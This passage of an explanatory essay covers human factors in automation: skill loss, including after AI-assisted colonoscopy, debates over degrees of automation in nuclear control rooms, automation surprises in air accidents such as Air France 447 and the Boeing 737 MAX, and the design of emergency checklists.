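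This supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more than her claim about manual control. It does not prove that automation caused the decline, because the study did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, and some may never have been good at these tasks. The link with mind-wandering is also ambiguous, because inattention may weaken the skill, or less skilled pilots may find it harder to follow what the automation is doing.

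In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

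| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

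However, the study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The bottom row of the table is a reason to suspect this. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, but here endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The patients may have been healthier in the second period. The endoscopists may also have been more rushed, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

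If AI was the cause, the endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth and searched less actively when it was off, rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times. Searching less actively would be closer to complacency, and reminding them to search might be enough to reverse it. Recordings of where they looked, or a test on standard videos before and after, could help separate the two explanations.

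### The nuclear simulator dispute

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. In this "lumberjack" model, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The degree of automation depends on how much the computer does and which stage of the work it takes over. The degree is low if the computer only gathers information and high if it also analyses the information, chooses an action and carries it out.

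The main support for the model is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment varied the degree of automation and measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with less awareness and worse performance after a failure. Awareness and performance after a failure were most likely to suffer when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Few of the experiments tested professionals doing realistic work, a weakness that several of the same researchers later acknowledged.

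In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Eight crews of three each used four versions of software that guided them through plant procedures, one manual and three increasingly automated. During a half-hour test of the plant's relief valves, one valve stuck open and the automated procedure could not continue. A further disturbance and then a reactor shutdown made the open valve matter again. To stop the loss of coolant, the crew had to close a backup valve, as the crew at Three Mile Island eventually did.

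The crews handled the fault about equally well regardless of the degree of automation, and their workload did not differ detectably. Their measured awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the software kept giving correct guidance, which should not make people worse at managing faults. They argued that a proper test would have had the software recommend a wrong step or stop working. However, many real failures begin outside the automation. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, gives the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example, because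 the automation followed its design but received unreliable input. The experiment is therefore relevant to equipment faults that automation cannot handle, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation gives bad advice.

The finding that awareness rose is weaker and does not deserve much weight. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators could also have worked out what mattered by the end of a scenario without having known it when the fault began.

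The critics also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference in handling the fault. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. The larger analysis again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely in this setting but does not prove that the effect is zero.

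The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more attention, while Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that they might reflect unfamiliar software. Both could be right, since experienced crews may find a task harder and still do it well. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation brought the benefits that the model predicts, but this does not affect the result on handling faults.

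Several factors could explain why the simulator and laboratory results differ. The crews had years of training and could correct one another, while most laboratory participants worked alone on a task they had just learned. A relief valve also failed in every scenario, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first scenario. Finally, the crews were dealing with one developing plant problem and had no unrelated task to distract them. In the 1993 experiment, complacency largely disappeared when participants had no other task.

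Comparing novices and professionals on the same tasks would help separate these explanations. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has done this for common control-room tasks, in three experiments with novices and one with formerly licensed operators. Skraaning's group has begun testing individual operators on faults that the automation hides and on automatic systems that work against each other, which should be harder tests than a stuck valve.

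None of this tests Bainbridge's premise about skill, because the same crews, with the same skills, used every version of the software. Showing how years of automation affect operators' skills would take a study that followed them over that time. For the short-term losses, there is good evidence from the simulator result that a trade-off is not inevitable for trained crews, and from the laboratory results and accidents such as China Airlines Flight 006 that it can happen. Accident reports can't show how often it happens, because they leave out the flights on which the crew noticed the problem in time.

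### Practice, partial automation and a role in the decision

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The study of airline pilots suggests that practice should include the thinking involved in flying as well as the manual control. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map display does not practise working out the aircraft's position.

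Regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, endoscopists still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice did not prevent it. People may also need feedback on what they missed, which a colonoscopy without AI does not provide.

Operators need to understand the automation too. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) drew on aviation for lessons on training drivers of partly automated cars. They observed that pilots had needed to know more about how automation works than people first expected. Training therefore becomes more important as automation improves, although managers may find it harder to justify paying for skills that operators rarely use. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest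 investment in training.

Another remedy is an intermediate level of automation, which leaves part of the task to the person. Endsley and Kiris found that people lost less awareness at intermediate levels than under full automation. The results also depend on which part the person keeps. In a later experiment on 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose between options, but performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

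These results do not fully agree with the meta-analysis, in which the drawbacks appeared mainly once automation began to choose actions. Designers therefore have reason to test particular arrangements instead of assuming that a middle level of automation is safest. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that scales of automation levels are useful for designing complex systems at all. Partial automation also loses some of the benefit of automating routine work. In the earlier example with 100 disturbances, if operators kept 30 of them for practice and mishandled 2% of those, there would be 0.6 accidents a year, slightly more than the 0.5 with fuller automation and less skilled operators.

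In a third approach, the computer recommends an action and a person decides. This helps only if the person can judge the recommendation. Bainbridge argued that the computer must therefore use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also warned that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who plan their own actions, and get no practice in planning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a similar concern about people who approve the actions of AI agents.

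Operators who judge every recommendation may lose the benefit of the automation. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

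## Surprise: when automation does what its operator did not expect

Even alert, well-practised operators can lose control when an automated system does something they did not expect or cannot explain. Such an action is called an automation surprise. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises in the 1990s, when many airline pilots were learning to use computerised cockpits. They found that pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge of the automation, and that the displays did little to reveal these gaps.

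In February 2009, a Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter gave its height as minus 8 feet. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it should just before touchdown, but the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

### Mode errors, startle and surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. The pilots of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in January 1992 used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. French investigators thought the crew had probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed was roughly 800 feet a minute. In vertical-speed mode, the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

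Sarter and Woods pointed out that operators can also lose track of the mode without making a wrong selection, because modern automation changes modes by itself. At Amsterdam, for example, the autothrottle switched to its landing mode and the crew missed the change.

Startle is an involuntary reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected. Lightning during a storm can startle pilots without surprising them, according to an Inside Science report on a model of startle and surprise by Annemarie Landman and colleagues. The captain who found the control wheel turned to one side because of a fuel leak was surprised but not startled, since nothing about the wheel was sudden. An autopilot that abruptly switches off can cause both startle and surprise.

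The startle reflex ends within a second or so, although it can affect thinking for longer. Surprise lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits, which Landman (2018) calls a "frame". If no frame fits, the person can't make sense of the instruments and becomes more stressed. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* also describes a narrowing of attention in which pilots may keep looking for evidence that supports a wrong frame. This resembles the fixation that Woods saw in nuclear crews.

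Pilots report surprise much more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle in a US incident database from 1994 to 2013. Pilots choose what to report, so these counts do not show how often either happens. Most surprises in the air have no serious consequences.

### Gottröra: a function nobody knew about

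On 27 December 1991 an MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off at lift-off and went into the engines, damaging their fans. A damaged engine can surge, meaning the airflow through it breaks down, often with loud bangs. Reducing thrust can stop the surging.

Burian and colleagues report that the right engine surged 25 seconds into the flight, the left engine surged 39 seconds later, and both had lost power by 77 seconds. Meanwhile, a function called automatic thrust restoration was increasing the thrust, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Its designers meant it to restore power if an engine failed after the pilots had throttled back for a quieter climb. The pilots did not notice the increase in thrust, and their airline did not know that the function existed. The pilots made an emergency landing near the village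 of Gottröra with smoke in the cockpit and blank screens. The aircraft broke into three pieces, but all 129 people aboard survived.

The bangs may well have startled the pilots, but the pilots could not feel surprised by a thrust increase they had not noticed. The increase was still an automation surprise because they did not expect it. Counts based on pilots' reports will therefore leave out some of the most dangerous surprises. The crew had not made a mode error. Attention to modes would not have prepared them for a function that their airline could not have taught them about.

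### Puerto Plata: too fast and too slow at once

In February 1996 a Boeing 757 crashed into the sea after taking off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic, killing all 189 people aboard. Investigators determined that one of its pitot tubes was probably completely blocked. A pitot tube faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft's computer calculates airspeed from the difference between that pressure and the pressure of the still air around the aircraft.

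If something seals the tube on the ground, the pressure inside it stays the same. The outside pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so the difference grows and the indicated speed rises. With the tube completely sealed at sea level in standard air, the indicator would read zero on the runway, about 250 knots at 3,000 feet and about 365 knots at 7,000 feet, whatever the aircraft's actual speed. This explains why the captain's airspeed indicator did not work during the take-off run and then appeared to recover.

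The autopilot also took its airspeed reading from the blocked tube. Responding to the false high speed, the autopilot raised the nose to 18 degrees and the autothrottle cut the power to a very low setting. Both are sensible ways to slow down, but the aircraft was already too slow. The overspeed warning sounded, and then the stick shaker activated, vibrating the control column to warn that the aircraft was about to stall. In a stall, the wings lose much of their lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

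The autopilot and autothrottle then disconnected. The first officer selected Altitude Hold to gain time, but the engines were producing too little power to hold the altitude. More than once, the pilots applied power and then removed it. According to Burian and colleagues, the pilots had agreed that the alternate airspeed indicator was correct but kept using the false readings on their main displays.

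The 757 had no specific alert for disagreement between its airspeed indicators. Two advisory messages had appeared, about the rudder and the speed trim, but their checklists would probably not have helped. The first officer intended to select Altitude Hold but misjudged what it could do at low power, so this was not a mode error in the strict sense. The cause of the crew's surprise was also unusually hard to work out, because no actual speed could have made both warnings correct.

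### Air France 447, from disconnection to stall

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The times below are from the 2012 report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and then the autothrust. One co-pilot takes control, corrects a roll and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly |
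| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot remarks that they have lost the speeds |
| about 2:10:36 | The airspeed on the left display becomes valid again, but the aircraft has been climbing steeply and losing speed |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying adds thrust and keeps the nose up |
| about 2:11:10 | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees |
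| about 2:11:40 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. All 228 people aboard die |

The aircraft stalled less than a minute after the disconnection. The original fault was fairly mild, because the aircraft had been flying steadily and would have stayed steady if the pilots had held roughly the same pitch and thrust.

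Startle is a reflex, so it may explain the first abrupt movement of the stick but not why the pilot kept pulling back for much of the next minute. Surprise explains that better, because the pilots had conflicting indications and never settled on an explanation, even after the airspeed displays had recovered.

The fault had also changed the flight controls from their normal mode, in which the computers prevent a stall, to one without that protection. Pulling the stick fully back is safe in normal mode, so the pilot may have made a mode error. The recordings do not show whether this happened. The other co-pilot announced the change of mode, but the pilot may not have acted on it.

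The stall warning later became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without them. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right remedy, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the sound alone could conclude that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

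The cockpit displayed a series of failure messages, none of which mentioned the blocked pitot tubes. The BEA concluded that these messages had not helped the crew diagnose the fault quickly or find the right procedure, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The BEA asked Europe's aviation regulator to study a dedicated warning for such cases. The recommendation was closed in February 2019, with the regulator's response rated "partially adequate".

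### The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

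When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements are, so the assumption about pilots helped set the standard MCAS had to meet.

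Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in an engineering simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement, not a fault that could cause it. In flight, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused the movement and also set off other alerts.

| What the pilots faced | Boeing's simulator test | The accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose moves down, column gets heavier, trim wheel turns | yes | yes |
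| Stick shaker warns of a stall | no | yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | no | yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | no | yes |

The extra alerts started before MCAS did, so the crews were already dealing with an apparent airspeed problem when the nose began to drop. Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for about 10 seconds at a time and stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, so it did not look much like the fault pilots had practised.

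Three crews encountered this fault, and each responded differently. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor after several MCAS inputs. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later reported that a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had helped.

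The next crew to fly the same aircraft, on 29 October, did not switch the motor off. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, and then retracted them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people aboard died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the problem.

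In November the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered an expanded procedure that described the fault. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 recognised the fault and switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the stabiliser was already too far out of position for this to be enough. They had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash the motor was evidently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

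### What investigators recommended and what is in force

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which amount to four requests:

- make Boeing and other manufacturers redo any safety assessment that assumed an immediate, correct response from pilots, this time including every alert the fault could cause
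- tell foreign regulators about the problem
- develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and require manufacturers to use them
- set design standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts sound, and then require such systems

FAA rules, updated in 2010, already required alerts to be understandable even when several occurred together. The difficulty was showing that a design met the rules when manufacturers could assume pilots would respond well.

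The US Congress added requirements in December 2020 and amended them two years later. The table takes the law from the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* and the section after it. Its certification date for the 737 MAX 10, 20 October 2026, comes from *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

| Requirement | Applies to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots prioritise | New airliner designs, unless the maker applied before 27 December 2020 | In force since December 2022 |
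| Realistic assumptions about pilot response time, based on tests or analysis | New or amended airliner designs | Takes effect only after the FAA issues the related regulations |
| Better angle-of-attack system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings | Newly built 737 MAX aircraft | Starts in October 2027 |
| The same two changes | Every 737 MAX in operation | Starts in October 2029 |

The MAX is exempt from the general alerting requirement. In a compromise, Congress waived the deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 but required Boeing's improvements across the fleet (Air Freight News, *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*). Boeing has to pay for the improvements (FAA, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*).

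These improvements address specific parts of the accidents. The new angle-of-attack system is meant to catch a false sensor reading, and silencing a false stall warning removes a serious distraction. A crew must still decide which of three checklists to do first. Before the MAX resumed US passenger flights in December 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once for each event. The FAA (2026) also required updated flight-control software and alerting on the MAX 7 before approving it in August.

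Progress on general methods has been slower. An industry working group set up by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) made 15 recommendations on topics that included pilot response time and assumptions about crews. In October 2024, five years after the NTSB asked for design standards, an advisory subcommittee of the FAA (2024) was still urging that research on advanced alerting begin as soon as possible. It expected the research to take several years.

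### Practising with unpredictable faults

Designers cannot foresee every confusing combination of alerts, so pilots also need to cope with surprise. Landman tested whether unpredictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled differently from their airliners. The researchers assigned the pilots mostly at random but moved three to balance the groups' experience.

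Both groups practised the same faults in 14 short runs, about 30 minutes of flying. Six runs involved an engine failure on take-off, four an engine failure in the air and four a jammed rudder. Pilots in the control group knew what would fail and how to respond, and they flew similar runs one after another. Before the first run of each pair, pilots in the other group knew only that something would fail, and the type of fault, its timing, the side it affected and the wind varied.

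The main test combined the faults in a new way. During take-off the right engine gradually fell to 40% of its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to realise that as the aircraft slowed, the uneven thrust would overpower the remaining controls. They could land faster than usual, use little power in a steeper approach or reduce the thrust of the good engine. They had practised handling uneven thrust but not this landing.

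| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle at the critical speed of 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

Three pilots in the control group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made the situation worse. The difference in successful landings is too large to be explained by chance, even with such small groups.

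The unpredictable group did not identify the engine failure any faster, taking 22 seconds on average compared with 20.5 for the other group. They rated the events as easier to understand, and their use of the throttle suggests they better understood what uneven thrust would do next. A steering test found no difference in manual skill.

The practice did not clearly help in another test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed. The group given unpredictable practice took 118 seconds to identify the problem and the control group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots the principles behind particular faults rather than a general ability to handle unexpected events.

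The study also measured performance immediately after practice, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts. The pilots flew alone, without checklists, in an unfamiliar aircraft. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had briefly lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them something useful. The difference in landings remained significant without those three. An airline deciding how much of its predictable training to replace would need a trial with its own aircraft and two-person crews, and a test some months later.

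### Is "surprise" another name for pilot error?

Surprise can be a reason for pilot error, but the two are different. The NTSB quotes an FAA definition of pilot error as an action or decision by the pilot that caused or contributed to an accident. The pilots of Flight 447 held the nose up in a stall, which was an error even if surprise was the reason. Pilots also make errors without being surprised, as when they forget a routine step, and most surprises do not lead to an accident.

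The objection is stronger when applied to accident reports. The BEA gave startle a major role in the loss of control of Air France 447. Nobody had measured the pilot flying's startle, so the BEA had to infer it largely from the pilot's behaviour, including the abrupt control movements that startle was supposed to explain. Investigators could use the same reasoning to attribute almost any mistake to startle.

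Experiments can avoid this circularity by measuring the reaction separately from the flying. Chen (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had pilots respond to sounds as a second task during simulated in-flight events. Pilots responded more slowly when they were more startled, after adjustment for differences between pilots and between events. However, some earlier studies found that startle had little effect or even went with better performance. When Chen compared whole scenarios, the more startling ones did not reliably produce slower responses, probably because workload and other differences mattered more.

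Landman's experiment is better evidence that the distinction is useful. Two groups of pilots had similar experience and manual skill, but after different practice one group had eight failed landings and the other had one. "Pilot error" describes the failed landings in both groups equally well, so it does not explain the difference. The pilots also rated how surprised they were, but this is weaker evidence because they did so after the flight, when a bad outcome could have made the events seem more surprising.

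Individual performance still matters. Before Flight 447, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and kept control, and one Lion Air crew landed safely with the fault that led to the next crew's fatal crash. The design alone cannot explain these differences, although a third pilot in the cockpit may partly explain why the first Lion Air crew landed safely.

For a designer, it matters more that none of the three MAX crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Even if all three made errors, Boeing's safety assessment was wrong about how pilots would respond, and better pilots on one flight would not have corrected that assessment. An explanation based on surprise can also be specific enough to check. On the MAX, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, but the alerts suggested an airspeed problem. Researchers can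 give other crews the same alerts in a simulator and see how they respond.

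## Checklists, procedures and training for abnormal events

Checklists and training prepare crews well for some emergencies and badly for others. In a NASA review, Burian and colleagues searched a US database of voluntary incident reports for emergencies and abnormal situations between January 1999 and July 2000. They found slightly more than 250 reports from pilots, 107 of them relevant. They then separated textbook emergencies from the rest. A textbook emergency involves a single malfunction, such as the failure of one engine, that crews practise often and that has a good checklist.

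| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Non-textbook | 6 | 79 | 7% |

The 7% may understate how often crews handle non-textbook emergencies well, because pilots usually file a report when something has gone wrong. As an invented example, suppose crews handle 900 of 1,000 such emergencies well, but report only 1% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The database would then hold 9 successes and 80 failures, and a true success rate of 90% would appear to be about 10%. Also, nobody checks the pilots' accounts.

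The contrast between the two rows is harder to dismiss, because selective reporting would have to affect them very differently to produce it. That is possible, since pilots may enjoy reporting that their training paid off. Some of the gap also comes from the definitions, because an emergency counted as textbook only if it had a good checklist, and a poor checklist was one of the problems that could count as "not handled well".

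The reports are better evidence of particular gaps, because one reliable account is enough to show that a gap exists. One crew found no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Another lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing, used a checklist written for the same failure in flight, and ran off the end of the taxiway. A pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the procedure six times in a row, with no guidance on when to stop. Many crews also seemed to regard the flight as normal again once they had finished the checklist, although the fault could still affect the landing.

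### How an emergency checklist works

Pilots keep their emergency checklists in a handbook or on a cockpit screen. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, compared 11 airline handbooks for five types of aircraft and counted between 162 and 383 checklists in each. A crew first has to find the right one. Each checklist has a title, and often a short description of the condition, to help the pilots confirm that it fits.

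Some checklists begin with memory items, which are steps that pilots must perform before they have time to read anything. One pilot reads out the remaining steps and carries them out in order. Which steps apply can depend on the circumstances, such as whether a failed engine restarts. The crew leaves other items until the approach, when the fault may change the landing speed or the braking. Some checklists also have "opt-out gates", where the crew should abandon the remaining steps if something more urgent comes up. After both engines fail, for example, the crew should stop trying to restart them when it is time to prepare for landing.

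Airlines disagree about how much pilots should memorise. Their handbooks contained between 1 and 87 memory items each, and varied a great deal even for the same type of aircraft. About 12% of the items were conditions, waiting times or notes rather than actions. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* cites a 2005 study by Au, which found that pilots made numerous errors in recalling memory items even without stress. Several airlines now print these steps on a quick reference card. Pilots then don't have to rely on memory, but they need a few seconds to find the card, so it suits a fire warning better than a stall.

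Working from memory is even riskier when the checklist does not call for it. In 1996 the flight engineer of a Boeing 727 responded to an air-conditioning fault without the checklist and opened a valve that the checklist said to close. The cabin lost pressure, and the captain, the flight engineer and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness. The first officer, who had put on an oxygen mask at once, landed the aircraft.

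A checklist helps only if the crew can find it. In 1980 the crew of Saudia Flight 163 spent several minutes looking for a cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people aboard died. The misplaced checklist was only part of the failure, because the aircraft had landed but nobody evacuated it in time. Burian suggests listing such a checklist under every name a pilot might look for.

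Screens linked to the aircraft's sensors can bring up the matching checklist automatically and mark completed steps. But between 13% and 36% of the checklists in the 11 handbooks had no corresponding alert, so pilots had to remember that they existed. An alert can also point to the wrong checklist. Simulator crews who saw a low oil pressure message often ran the oil pressure checklist, although the pressure was low because the engine had stopped.

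### When to stop and land

On 2 September 1998 the pilots of Swissair Flight 111, flying from New York to Geneva, smelled something odd in the cockpit. About 20 minutes later the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. Canadian investigators estimated that the crew's smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete.

A shorter checklist would probably not have saved this flight. The investigators concluded that even if the pilots had started an approach to Halifax as soon as they noticed the smell, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they arrived. Still, the designers had assumed more time than a fire may allow. The investigators also reviewed 15 in-flight fires from 1967 to 1998 and found that crews had an average of 17 minutes, with a range of 5 to 35, between detecting the fire and ditching, making a forced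 landing or crashing. All of these fires ended badly, so the average doesn't apply to every smell of smoke, but a crew can't tell at the start which kind of fire it has.

*Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) recommends putting the instruction to land near the start of a fire checklist. Diverting costs the airline money and may be unnecessary. Burian and colleagues cite a count of 200 false cargo smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. If the crew starts descending while continuing to investigate, they can still either land or continue the flight. The checklist can also remind pilots that they may break rules in an emergency. During a cargo fire in 1996, a first officer began slowing down to obey a speed limit, and the captain had to urge him to keep the speed up.

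Pilots also need to know when to stop trying to fix a fault. In January 2000 the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 finished the checklist for a jammed stabiliser, but it stayed jammed. They kept experimenting with the stabiliser, which seems to have made the aircraft harder to control, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. Earlier, a dispatcher had warned the captain that landing in Los Angeles would probably mean a delay of an hour or more. A written instruction to leave the stabiliser alone and land would have given the captain a clear reason to resist this pressure.

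In some emergencies, crews have almost no time to read checklists. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed 13 minutes later and everyone else survived. The pilots estimated that they had completed all or large parts of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, which is an average of 46 seconds each while also flying a damaged aircraft. The first officer recalled consulting the printed checklists only twice, once for the landing speed and once for the evacuation. No layout could have let them read 17 checklists in that time, so they depended on knowing them beforehand.

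### Designing for a person under stress

Stress narrows attention, which psychologists call tunnelling. A pilot worried about one falling gauge may not notice the others. Stress also reduces working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Pilots then find it harder to combine several clues, do arithmetic or return to a task after an interruption. Well-practised movements suffer much less, so a pilot may still fly smoothly while misunderstanding the situation. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but the incident reports describe similar lapses. One crew dealing with a loss of cabin pressure at night struggled to read the checklist and only later thought of turning up the lights.

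| Effect of stress | What can go wrong | What the checklist can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attention narrows | The crew watches one gauge and misses the rest | Name the other readings to check |
| Working memory shrinks | The crew forgets that a hydraulic fault will weaken the brakes | Repeat the warning among the landing steps |
| Arithmetic gets harder | The crew miscalculates the runway length it needs | Print the answers in a table |
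| Interruptions do more damage | The crew skips a step or takes the wrong branch | Mark finished steps and avoid jumps between pages |

Abnormal procedures can require awkward arithmetic. One handbook told pilots to multiply the normal landing distance by a factor between 1.1 and 1.725, depending on the failure. Some simulator instructors advised crews to double the distance instead. If the normal distance is 5,000 feet and the factor is 1.725, the aircraft needs 8,625 feet, while doubling gives 10,000. Doubling gives a safe margin for the landing itself, but it would lead a crew to reject a 9,000-foot runway that was long enough, and perhaps to stay in the air with a fire on board. A printed table of adjusted distances would avoid both the calculation and the error.

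These remedies conflict with the need for a short checklist, because each reminder adds a line. Some airlines put everything the crew will need until landing into one long checklist, an approach called "get in, stay in". Others keep each checklist short and send pilots from one to another. Burian found no standard for choosing between the two designs and called for experiments that compare errors and workload under each. Until those experiments are done, the choice should depend on how much time the fault is likely to leave the crew.

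### Naming the fault or protecting the plant

All of these checklists are easier to use if the crew knows what has failed. An event-based procedure starts from a diagnosis, such as "outlet valve blocked", and lists the response to that fault. A symptom-based procedure starts from what the operator can see and protects the plant's vital functions whatever the cause. For a drum that is filling up, it might tell the operator to cut the feed if the level passes 80% and is still rising.

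Nuclear plants adopted symptom-based procedures after the Three Mile Island accident, where a wrong diagnosis had led the crew to cut the flow of cooling water. In the version developed for Westinghouse reactors, operators check six functions in a fixed order:

- stopping the nuclear chain reaction
- cooling the reactor core
- removing heat through the steam generators
- protecting the reactor vessel from damage by pressure and sudden cooling
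- keeping the containment building intact
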